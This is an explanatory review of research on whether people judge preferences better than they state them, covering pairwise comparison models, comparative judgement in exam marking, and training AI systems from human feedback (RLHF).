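# Evidence that people judge preferences and values better than they can state them

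## What judging, stating and demonstrating mean, and how to compare them

People can often pick the better of two options without being able to say what makes it better. In an experiment on how users tell a language model what they want, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*) asked some participants to write a short paragraph on which email addresses a piece of software should accept. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted an address ending in .edu, which the written rule had left out.

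The claim under test is that people typically judge preferences and values better than they can state them. Judging means choosing between, rating or accepting options that someone else has supplied. Stating means putting into words what one wants or the principle one follows, without options to choose from.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi expressed an earlier version of this idea when he remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a face, which we can pick out among a million without being able to say how. He argued that we rely on the face's features while attending to the whole, and that we can report poorly or not at all what we know only by relying on it in this way. He called this tacit knowing. We can check whether someone has recognized the right person, but we can seldom check a judgment about a preference or value in a similar way.

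The question matters in practice because some proposals would have an AI draft a statement of human values for people to approve or reject. That would spare people the writing, but it would help only if their approval reflected what they value and not just how well the draft reads.

### Producing a goal and judging one

Besides stating a goal in ordinary language, a programmer can write a formal specification, which is code or a formula that a machine can optimize, and anyone with the skill can demonstrate the behavior. These methods differ greatly in difficulty. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of very short video clips and asking which was better. *Learning from human preferences*, a post by OpenAI, one of the two AI companies behind the work, describes the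 backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The hard part was writing the formal specification. Stating the goal took one word, and the researchers started from a goal in ordinary language and had the person judge how well the clips fulfilled it. The backflip is therefore good evidence that judging can work better than writing a formula, but it is no evidence that people struggle to put their goals into words.

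Demonstration can fail because people lack the skill to perform what they want. Few people could steer a many-jointed robot with a nonhuman body through a backflip, however clearly they pictured one. Even when they have the skill, they may perform something other than what they want. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator and later returned as passengers of a simulated autonomous car. The car drove in four styles, including the student's own, which the researchers had disguised. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task, so copying their driving would not have given them the ride they liked best there. The preferred style was on average more defensive. On each task, 80 to 93% favored the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which one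 that was. The sample is small, and people may want something different as passengers, so the students may still have driven the way they wanted to as drivers.

Judging also comes in more than one form. A person may choose between outcomes, often in a pairwise comparison (picking the better of two options), or may accept a written principle. The two can conflict. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested six principles of rational choice between lotteries. One was transitivity, which requires anyone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. Accepting a principle had consequences, because it could then be used to make a choice for the participant. Participants accepted the principles about 85% of the time and deliberately reversed versions only about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing with whatever they read. Yet those who had accepted a principle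 later broke it about as often as those who had declined it.

Evidence about one of these pairs does not necessarily apply to another. Success in training robots from people's comparisons does not show that people can vet a written list of values, and someone who approves such a list may still make choices that conflict with it.

### Standards for "better"

Economists draw a related distinction between stated preferences, which are what people say they want or would choose, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people actually choose or reward. These terms do not match stating and judging exactly. For example, someone who ticks one of two boxes in a survey is judging, but the result is a stated preference.

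Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) argue in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that revealed preferences do not always show what people really want. They distinguish them from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They cite four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, 25 to 43% were enrolled six months after hire; when they had to opt out, 86 to 96% were. Since the change in default is unlikely to have changed the workers' interests, enrollment alone does not show what those interests were.

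Without an authority of that kind, "better" could refer to several standards. The least demanding is consistency over time, which means giving the same answer to the same question on another day. An answer that changes from day to day can hardly reflect a settled preference, but a person can also give the same wrong answer every time.

Predicting later choices is a stricter test, and it suits anyone building a system that has to anticipate its user. But the later choice may be the worse one. Beshears and colleagues give the example of an investment that costs 4 units of well-being and returns 6 units one period later. Suppose a person gives the future half the weight of the present. Viewed in advance, the cost counts as 2 and the benefit as 3, so the person plans to invest. When the day comes, the cost counts as 4 and the benefit still as 3, so the person backs out. A statement made in advance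 would have predicted this choice badly, but it is not obvious that the choice should override the statement.

Measuring later satisfaction takes into account how a choice turned out. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let people choose a poster to take home, after asking some of them to think about the reasons for their preferences. That group chose a different type of poster from the others and was less satisfied with it three weeks later. The researchers suggest that people who look for reasons focus on attributes that are easy to put into words. Another measure is agreement with a known right answer, or the nearest thing available. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings, and students who had analyzed their reasons agreed less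 with the experts. It is open to doubt, though, whether an expert can be right about which jam a student likes. Everyone in both studies also made a judgment in the end, so the results show that looking for reasons can make a judgment worse, but not how well a written statement would have done.

The last standard is what people endorse on reflection, once they see the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants the principle they had accepted next to the choices that broke it, and let them change either, both or neither. Participants changed the choices to fit the principle in 47% of violations, gave up the principle in 13%, and left the contradiction in place in just over a third. They therefore kept the principle and revised the choices more often than the reverse, though a later paper suggests that this result is narrower than it first looked. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois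 and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzes the data and adds a new study of one of the principles with 451 people. It confirms that people want to follow the principles, but finds that they treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six. It suggests that people may not recognize violations of the more demanding principles even when someone points them out. If so, how well people understand a principle limits how reliable their reflection is as a standard.

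The same choice can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in a second run. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis, found that people have a large and robust tendency to evaluate past experiences by their peak and their end.

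The students were consistent when they answered the question in two versions, and the researchers had to replace only two people for contradicting themselves. Their choice of the longer trial also fitted their memories, since most recalled it as causing less discomfort overall. But measured by pain as it happened, it was clearly the worse choice, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman and colleagues call it a mistake, and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in. One student, on comparing the durations, muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense. Stating might well have done better than judging here, since most people asked in the abstract would presumably say that they want less pain.

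### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison of judging and stating would test the same people on both tasks, using the same content and scoring standard. It would also correct for guessing, since random guesses pick the better of two options half the time but rarely produce a correct written principle. If a person either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share of answers they know is (p − g)/(1 − g), where p is the share they get right and g is the share that guessing alone would get right. A score of 75% on pairwise comparisons would then mean that the person knew the answer in half the cases.

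Correcting for guessing can also make people look better informed than the raw figures suggest. With four driving styles to choose from, students guessing at random would have misidentified their own about 75% of the time, ignoring ties. In fact 46 to 67% did, so they recognized something of their own driving, though not much. When people are asked to approve or reject a principle, the equivalent of guessing is a habit of saying yes, which Nielsen and Rehbeck measure with reversed principles.

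The experiment with the email addresses comes fairly close to these conditions. Li and colleagues gave participants five minutes either to write a paragraph about what they wanted or to respond to examples or questions, by one of several methods. The topics were email addresses, online articles, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. A language model, GPT-4, then used each person's responses or paragraph to predict that person's yes-or-no verdicts on new cases. The predictions were scored by how much they improved on GPT-4's predictions with no information about the person, which corrects for guessing. Answers to yes-or-no questions written by GPT-4 led to better predictions than the paragraphs on all three topics, though the study was too small to establish the difference on the bread question. For email addresses, predictions from the paragraphs were slightly worse than those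 made with no information, possibly by chance.

This result doesn't settle the matter, for three reasons. First, each method had a separate group of only 20 to 30 participants per topic. Second, the questions raised considerations that the paragraph writers had to think of unaided, so part of the credit belongs to whoever supplied the options. (Supplied options can also limit people. The passengers in the driving study could pick only the best of four styles, and perhaps none was the one they wanted.) Third, the study used participants' judgments as the standard. When the participant's rule about .com and .co.uk conflicted with their judgment of the .edu address, the judgment counted as correct. That is reasonable for software that must predict its user, but it favors judging over stating, and a participant who saw the rule and the judgment side by side might have kept the rule.

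### How much a single comparison can carry

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a pairwise comparison can provide at most one bit of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, and it halves the possibilities. Even with a flawless judge, 900 comparisons, roughly the number the backflip took, carry at most 900 bits. This limit is strict only when people must choose one of the two options. Christiano and colleagues also let people answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them, and a question with more possible answers can carry somewhat more information.

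In practice, a comparison usually yields less than one bit. If the asker already expects one answer with probability p, the reply carries on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is one bit when p is a half and about 0.47 when p is 0.9. Errors also reduce the information. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, and so wrongly 5% of the time. At that rate a comparison carries at most about 0.71 bits, and 900 comparisons carry at most about 640. The options can also be too similar for the person to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast its owner prefers to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would split the range in half, but the owner can't tell those speeds apart, so the answer would carry almost no information.

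A sentence can carry much more information than a comparison. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter over stretches of 100 letters. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists his result alongside later estimates, most of which are higher. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) uses a round figure of 1 bit per character, partly because modern language models can compress Wikipedia articles to about that. At Shannon's rate, a sentence of 100 letters could carry as much information as 60 to 130 perfect comparisons.

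How much information a statement conveys depends on what the reader already knows. "Do a backflip" has 13 characters, but it tells anyone who knows what a backflip is what the robot needed about 900 comparisons to learn. The 2017 learning system had no such knowledge. A statement can also carry more information than a yes-or-no judgment and still be wrong. The rule that email addresses should end with .com or co.uk took about 50 characters, and a single yes to a .edu address, which carries at most one bit, contradicted it.

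## How comparisons become a scale, and whether they are more reliable than scores

A single comparison carries little information, so ranking many options requires many comparisons. The usual method for combining them goes back to 1927, when the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment. Thurstone assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions vary around an average, and a person comparing two objects picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. The object with the lower average often wins when the two averages are close, but rarely when they are far apart. The share of wins therefore shows how far apart the averages are, even though nobody has scored either object.

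### From wins to values

In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) set out three assumptions behind the simplest version of the law: people judge by comparing one thing with another; a judge's general leniency or severity cancels out, because it affects both objects equally; and no judgment influences the next.

Thurstone described the varying impressions with a bell curve. Most researchers now use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which has a simpler formula. If a and b are the values of options A and B, the probability that someone prefers A is

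P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

The gap a − b is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. AI developers use this formula to train reward models, which predict human judgments.

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Odds of 75 to 25 are 3 to 1, so each gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The gap between A and C is 2 ln 3, or ln 9, so the odds are 9 to 1. The model therefore predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Thurstone's bell curve gives almost the same answer, 91%.

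If A beat C only 60% of the time, chance could explain this only in a small sample. If each of the two 75% figures came from 100 comparisons, the margin of error for the predicted rate of A beating C would run from about 83% to 94%. A rate of 60% in another 100 comparisons would fall well outside that range, and giving each option a single value could not then account for all three results.

One possible reason is that the judges want different things. Imagine 100 people, of whom 50 rank the options A, B, C, 25 rank them C, A, B, and 25 rank them B, C, A. Then 75 prefer A to B and 75 prefer B to C, but only 50 prefer A to C. Each person is consistent, but a common scale doesn't fit their combined choices. If fewer than 50 preferred A to C, some of them would have contradicted themselves. Another possible reason is that people judge different pairs on different qualities, such as style for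 A and B but accuracy for A and C.

Even when the model fits, the gaps on the scale come entirely from judges disagreeing with each other or being inconsistent themselves. If every judge chose A over B every time, the formula would put A infinitely far ahead. Whitehouse and Pollitt's software avoids this by adding two imaginary essays to the data, one that won all its comparisons and one that lost them all. The scale also has no fixed zero. Adding ten to every value changes none of the predictions, so the values show which options are better and by how much, but not whether any of them is good, which someone approving or rejecting a draft needs to know.

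### Comparing essays instead of marking them

The largest body of evidence on whether comparisons are reliable comes from schools. In 2004 the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed that examiners stop marking essays against a written scheme and instead say which of two essays is better, with a computer working out the ranking. This is a useful case for comparing judging with stating, because a marking scheme is an attempt to state what makes an essay good.

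Whitehouse and Pollitt tried the method on 564 geography essays about river flooding. Their 23 judges, all teachers or examiners, had two general statements of what matters in geography but no marking scheme. They made 3,519 comparisons, about 12 per essay, which covered only 2.2% of the possible pairs. Each comparison typically took a little over two minutes. The ranking had a reliability of 0.97. An earlier trial by Pollitt, in which 54 judges made 8,161 comparisons of 1,000 pieces of children's writing, had reached 0.96. When two examiners marked answers to a similar geography question in the ordinary way, their marks correlated at only 0.59.

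The reliability figure is the share of the variation in the essays' values that is not due to error. The values in the geography study had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical error of 0.81, so their reliability was 1 − 0.81²/4.96², or about 0.97.

Comparing 0.97 with 0.59 is unfair, however, because 0.97 is the reliability of a ranking that pools about 12 judgments of each essay, while 0.59 is the reliability of a single mark. The standard formula for averaging marks, which assumes that markers' errors are independent, gives the average of 12 marks a reliability of about 0.95. Most of the apparent advantage of comparisons could therefore come from the number of judgments.

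### How adaptive pairing inflates the figure

Another problem with the figure of 0.97 is how the software chose the pairs. After the first few rounds, it matched essays with similar estimated values so that judges wouldn't waste time on pairs with an obvious winner. Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, objected that this method, called adaptive pairing, also makes the results look more reliable than they are. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which the reliability figure rose above 0.8 even when the data were random.

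Suppose that all the essays are equally good and that coin tosses decide every comparison. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software then pairs them with other early winners. They now win about half the time, but against opponents with high estimated values, so their own estimates stay high. They are rarely compared with the essays that lost early, so few results can correct the error. The estimated values end up widely spread purely because of early luck.

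*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) found the same inflation with real English essays. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing, 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, and 0.70 in a separate study with random pairs. The version published a year later put the last two figures at 0.84 and 0.72. The ranking from random pairs agreed slightly better with the chief examiner's marks than the adaptive ranking did, both for the same essays and for different ones. If adaptive pairing had removed almost all the error, its ranking should have agreed better.

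Other data support this. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) reanalyzed 101 sets of comparisons. Among those with up to about 50 comparisons per item, reliability averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without. They also cite an analysis of 49 assessments without adaptive pairing, which found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. These results make a reliability of 0.97 from about 12 comparisons hard to believe.

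Supporters of the adaptive method have largely conceded the point. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* recounts the dispute from their side, including the flaws Bramley found and the software team's remedy. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), one company made its pairing less adaptive, and the largest provider, No More Marking, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own. In the paper's view, these changes are regrettable because adaptive pairing extracts more information from each judgment. The reliability figure is inflated because of how researchers measure the error, and a better measure would let them keep the efficient pairing.

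### Whether the rankings measure the right thing

Judges can agree with one another and still reward the wrong qualities. In the geography study, the ranking correlated at 0.63 with the marks the essays had received in the real exam. That correlation is modest, but unreliable marks limit how high it could go. If the marks had a reliability of 0.59 and the ranking one of 0.97, the correlation could not exceed about 0.76 even if both measured exactly the same thing.

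The judges could also type a short comment after each decision. Several mentioned the strength or depth of a student's argument, although the words "argue" and "argument" don't appear in the marking scheme. The judges seem to have picked up on a quality that the written standard left out. But they could state that quality once they had two essays in front of them, so its absence from the scheme is evidence that the scheme's writers overlooked it, not that it can't be put into words.

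Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, came closest to a fair test. They had 150 English essays that one group of examiners had compared in random pairs and another group of 17 had marked. To separate the effect of comparing from the effect of pooling many judgments, they replaced each comparison with one based on marks, in which the winner was the essay that a single marker had given the higher mark. They checked how well each set of scores predicted the students' coursework and their results in English Literature.

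| Scoring method | Judgments per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker's severity | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, adjusted and averaged | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Imitation comparisons, from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
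| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The real comparisons predicted better than a single mark but no better than the imitations, so Benton and Gallacher detected no benefit from seeing two essays side by side. Two adjusted marks did at least as well in less time, even though the examiners who compared essays had experience of marking that exam paper and those who gave the marks had none. With at most 128 students in each correlation, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance, and the marking times are rough estimates from a questionnaire. There was no sign that comparing led examiners to reward something else, such as length. Their ranking correlated at 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks, close to the maximum that the ranking's reliability allowed.

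This is only one study of one kind of essay. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs note in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) that the method is spreading to high-stakes tests despite relatively little research on its use.

A newer study does find an advantage in comparing. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as brush technique and composition. Each expert first rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared the same paintings in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when based on comparisons (0.80 on a measure from 0 to 1) than on ratings (0.70). The scales may explain part of the difference from the essay study, because the essay markers had a 40-mark scale, whereas a five-point scale forces many paintings into ties. The experts also used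 the five points very differently, with average ratings from 2.30 to 3.65.

The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7. One expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from the comparisons of all five experts in a group. Three experts' ratings correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings, and took about a fifth as long as one expert's comparisons. With a fixed budget, it may therefore be better to ask more people for quick ratings. Zhao and colleagues also needed the ratings to fix the position of the scale, because comparisons have no zero. For this they used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

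### When ratings and comparisons conflict

If ratings and comparisons both measured a single underlying value, the answer with the higher rating should tend to win a direct comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People rated individual answers from 1 to 7 or chose between the two answers in a pair, with "equal" as an option. The ratings and the choices conflicted for about 59% of the pairs.

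That well-known figure overstates the conflict. For 45% of the pairs, one method produced a winner and the other a tie. The two methods produced opposite winners for only 14% of the pairs, or a third of those for which both produced a winner. Also, 13 people gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons, so the figure doesn't show that people contradicted themselves, as later papers sometimes assume it does.

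Some of the conflict must therefore be ordinary disagreement between people, and the study's data can be used to estimate how much. Bansal and colleagues checked how often one person's choice matched the majority of three others who had compared the same pair. They gave half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives almost the same agreement, about 63%, though pooling several people's judgments on both sides should have raised it somewhat. On this evidence, switching from ratings to comparisons caused little more conflict than switching to another person.

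People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated their comparisons of AI answers after three days chose the same side 68% of the time.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same people rate two AI answers on a five-point scale and then choose between them. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in the answers' helpfulness ratings. When the ratings were equal, people still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases, which suggests that a five-point scale is too coarse to register small differences. Both findings are consistent with ratings and choices reflecting a single underlying value. But people who have just rated two answers can easily make their choice match their ratings, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences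 for each pair, which removed outliers. The correlation would probably be lower for one person's judgments on separate days.

Other evidence suggests that rating an answer leads people to check it against the task, while comparing two answers leads them to look for differences. Bansal and colleagues built two versions of an AI system, one that selected its answers using ratings and one that selected them using comparisons. When people compared the systems' answers with those of a third system, the version based on comparisons won 45% of the time and the version based on ratings won 39%. When people rated the answers instead, the two versions did about equally well. In one of the pairs they examined closely, people who compared the answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.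 People can also judge answers differently simply because they see two together.

### One scale or several

A single scale works best when one person judges one quality. The painting experts compared paintings on one quality at a time, and no expert contradicted themselves in more than 4.5% of the sets of three paintings they judged. Examiners who share a professional standard can also come close to a common scale. Whitehouse and Pollitt found that the judges who differed most from the rest were mostly those with no relevant examining experience.

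Comparisons can be less reliable when they depend on personal taste. Kinnear and colleagues collected data from studies that used random pairs, and three of the datasets had a reliability below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. In all three, members of the public compared food or drink (cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza). More comparisons would make the average ranking more precise, but people would still disagree about which items they prefer. Judgments about human values are probably more like judgments about coffee than about geography essays in this respect, at least where people disagree about those values.

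Another difficulty is that some answers may not reflect a preference at all. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time can have a real but weak preference, which developers can reasonably use. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgments.) But people also answer questions on which they have no opinion, or respond to the wording and order of the options. In a group, the same 75% could arise because everyone mildly prefers A, because three quarters strongly prefer A and a quarter strongly prefer B, or because half always choose A and the rest choose at random. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the pooled answers would give a gap of ln 3 in all three cases.

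## Training AI systems from comparisons instead of rules or demonstrations

A scale built from comparisons can also be used to train an AI system. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and gradually changes its behavior to collect more of a numerical reward. Normally a programmer writes the formula for that reward. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the formula with a reward model learned from people's comparisons. Other researchers had tried this with simpler systems, but this experiment made it practical for modern ones. Developers later used the same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models.

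### From clips to a reward

Training starts with an agent that acts at random. The software picks two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and a person compares them, usually in three to five seconds. The software then adjusts a reward model to fit all the answers so far, while the agent practices to earn as much predicted reward as it can. The agent's new behavior supplies the clips for later comparisons.

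The person judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward for every moment, so the reward model gives a value to each of the 15 to 60 moments in a clip of a simulated robot. These values add up to a score for the clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts people's choices from the scores. If one clip scores 3 and the other 2, the formula predicts that people will choose the first about 73% of the time, before any allowance for careless answers. If the person chooses the second, the software lowers the values of moments like those in the first clip and raises the values of moments like those in the second.

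People saw less than 1% of what the agent did. To make good use of their time, Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models to different samples of the answers and asked people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than picking clips at random.

Continuing to ask for comparisons throughout training mattered more. In tests with simulated answers, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless volleys. Early comparisons can't cover behavior the agent hasn't discovered yet.

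### What the comparisons achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested agents on eight simulated robot tasks that already had reward formulas. They hid the formulas from the agents, trained them on people's comparisons of video clips, and used the formulas only to measure the results. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well as agents that had the formulas. The researchers also tried simulated answers, which always favored the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, a human answer helped between half as much as a simulated one and just as much. On one task, though, human answers helped more, because people had been told to favor a robot that stood upright. This preference helped the agent more than the formula's own bonus for staying upright.

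Seven Atari games proved harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The best result was in Enduro, a racing game, where people favored any progress toward passing another car. The agent trained on their comparisons outperformed one that learned from the game's score using a standard method. The worst result was in Qbert, where the player changes the color of blocks by hopping on them. The agent never learned to beat the first level, and the researchers suspect short Qbert clips are confusing and hard to evaluate. The instructions stated the goal clearly: change as many blocks as you can, and don't jump off the side or run into enemies. Simulated answers based on the true score did eventually produce a good player, so the weak point was probably how people judged the clips.

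The method, though, was meant to teach behavior for which nobody had a formula. The robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the move from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Another robot learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars, although changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and also judged the videos that serve as evidence of success. They knew what they wanted and how the method worked, so these examples don't show how well other people could have taught the same behavior.

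### A goal that people could already state

For the tasks with existing formulas, contractors made most of the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Before judging a game, they also had to play it for five minutes. For a hopping robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved further to the right or, if the clips were roughly tied, the one in which its center was higher. This is a complete rule for ranking clips, and the contractors only had to apply it by eye. As with the backflip, the researchers could state the goal, and they used comparisons to convey it to a system that could not follow written instructions.

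Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks, and chose comparisons mainly for that reason. But they give no figures for people's consistency. Their experiment testing comparisons against scores used true rewards in place of human scores, which removed any human inconsistency from the scores. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the reward model had trouble predicting them. In the games, neither method was consistently better. The experiment is evidence about what a reward model can learn from, but it doesn't show which kind of judgment people make more reliably.

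Comparisons also leave out whatever the judge can't see. The official formulas for the robot tasks penalize large forces at the joints. A written rule could have kept this penalty, but the researchers removed it because the forces are invisible in a video clip.

### Errors in formulas and demonstrations

One reason to train AI systems from comparisons is that the alternatives can go badly. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train an agent on a simple task. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal was to avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. To write a reward, participants had to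 choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For 53% of them, the behavior that earned the most reward did not best achieve the goal, at least when the food and water were far apart.

One expert set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at almost every step, even though the ranking sounds sensible. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives, and it must then walk back to the water while losing 1 per step. The agent therefore earns the most by drinking forever and never eating.

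The task description already contained a formula that works, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97% of the experts added other rewards or penalties. Most (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time. The researchers had already put the goal into words, so the experts' mistake was to rate situations one at a time, which is itself a kind of judging. Booth and colleagues note that an earlier study found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who gave feedback to an agent. Their own study shows that formulas are easy to get wrong, but it did not test whether teaching the task through comparisons would have worked better.

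Demonstrations have a different weakness, which is that people do not always want a system to behave as they do. In the driving study described earlier, students usually wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did, but Basu and colleagues found that the difference depended on the situation. In a task where a slow car forced them to change lanes, several students had driven more cautiously than the car designed to be defensive, and the style they preferred was on average a little more aggressive than their own. One complained that the car had left more room than they would have, when it was repeating their own driving. Making every copy slightly more cautious would therefore not have given the students what they wanted.

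Asking the students to state their preferences might have failed here too. Most of them preferred the style they believed was their own, so many would probably have asked for a car that drives like them, and often they would have liked that car less. The mismatch may not affect everyone. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a study in which people who trusted autonomous technology wanted a car that matched their own driving.

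### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied RLHF to writing. They began with demonstrations, training a language model to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then hired people to compare pairs of summaries, collected about 65,000 comparisons and fitted a reward model to them. Finally, they trained the language model to earn a high reward, which they calculated as

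R = r − β log(π / π₀).

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary, π is the probability that the model in training would write that summary, and π₀ is the probability that the original imitating model would write it. The second term penalizes the model in training for drifting away from the imitating model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift toward text unlike anything the reward model has learned to score. As the researchers weakened the penalty, people judged the summaries to be better at first and then worse, even though the predicted scores were still high.

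People preferred summaries from a small RLHF model to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. A larger RLHF model tended to write longer summaries, but people still preferred them about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

The reward model also picked better summaries than ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by how much of its wording it shares with one a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest, using either ROUGE or the reward model to score them. Quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE. When people compared two summaries from an RLHF model, the one they preferred had the higher ROUGE score only about half the time, which is about what chance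 would give.

The test against demonstrations is less fair. The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own readers, often casually and without training, while the people who made the comparisons had detailed instructions, regular feedback and thousands of paid hours. A fair test would have required paying the same people to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford. Their result shows that comparisons can improve on readily available demonstrations, but careful demonstrations might have closed much of the gap.

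The researchers could state the qualities they wanted in a summary but not how to weigh them. Their instructions listed six qualities, including accuracy, clarity and capturing the essence of the post, roughly in order of importance. But the researchers also wrote that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality off against another, and that people would learn this through practice and feedback. This training worked fairly well. In one sample, the people they hired agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Words still helped, though, since the researchers' agreement with each other rose to about 95% when they discussed comparisons.

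### Once models could act on written instructions

Unlike the robots of 2017, which could learn a goal only from a reward, a language model can read a description of the goal. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people's written comments on 100 summaries were enough to improve a model's summaries. A language model revised the 100 summaries to follow the comments, and the researchers trained a model on the best revisions. People preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take 5 points, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used different models, so these results don't show that 100 comments are as useful as 65,000 comparisons.

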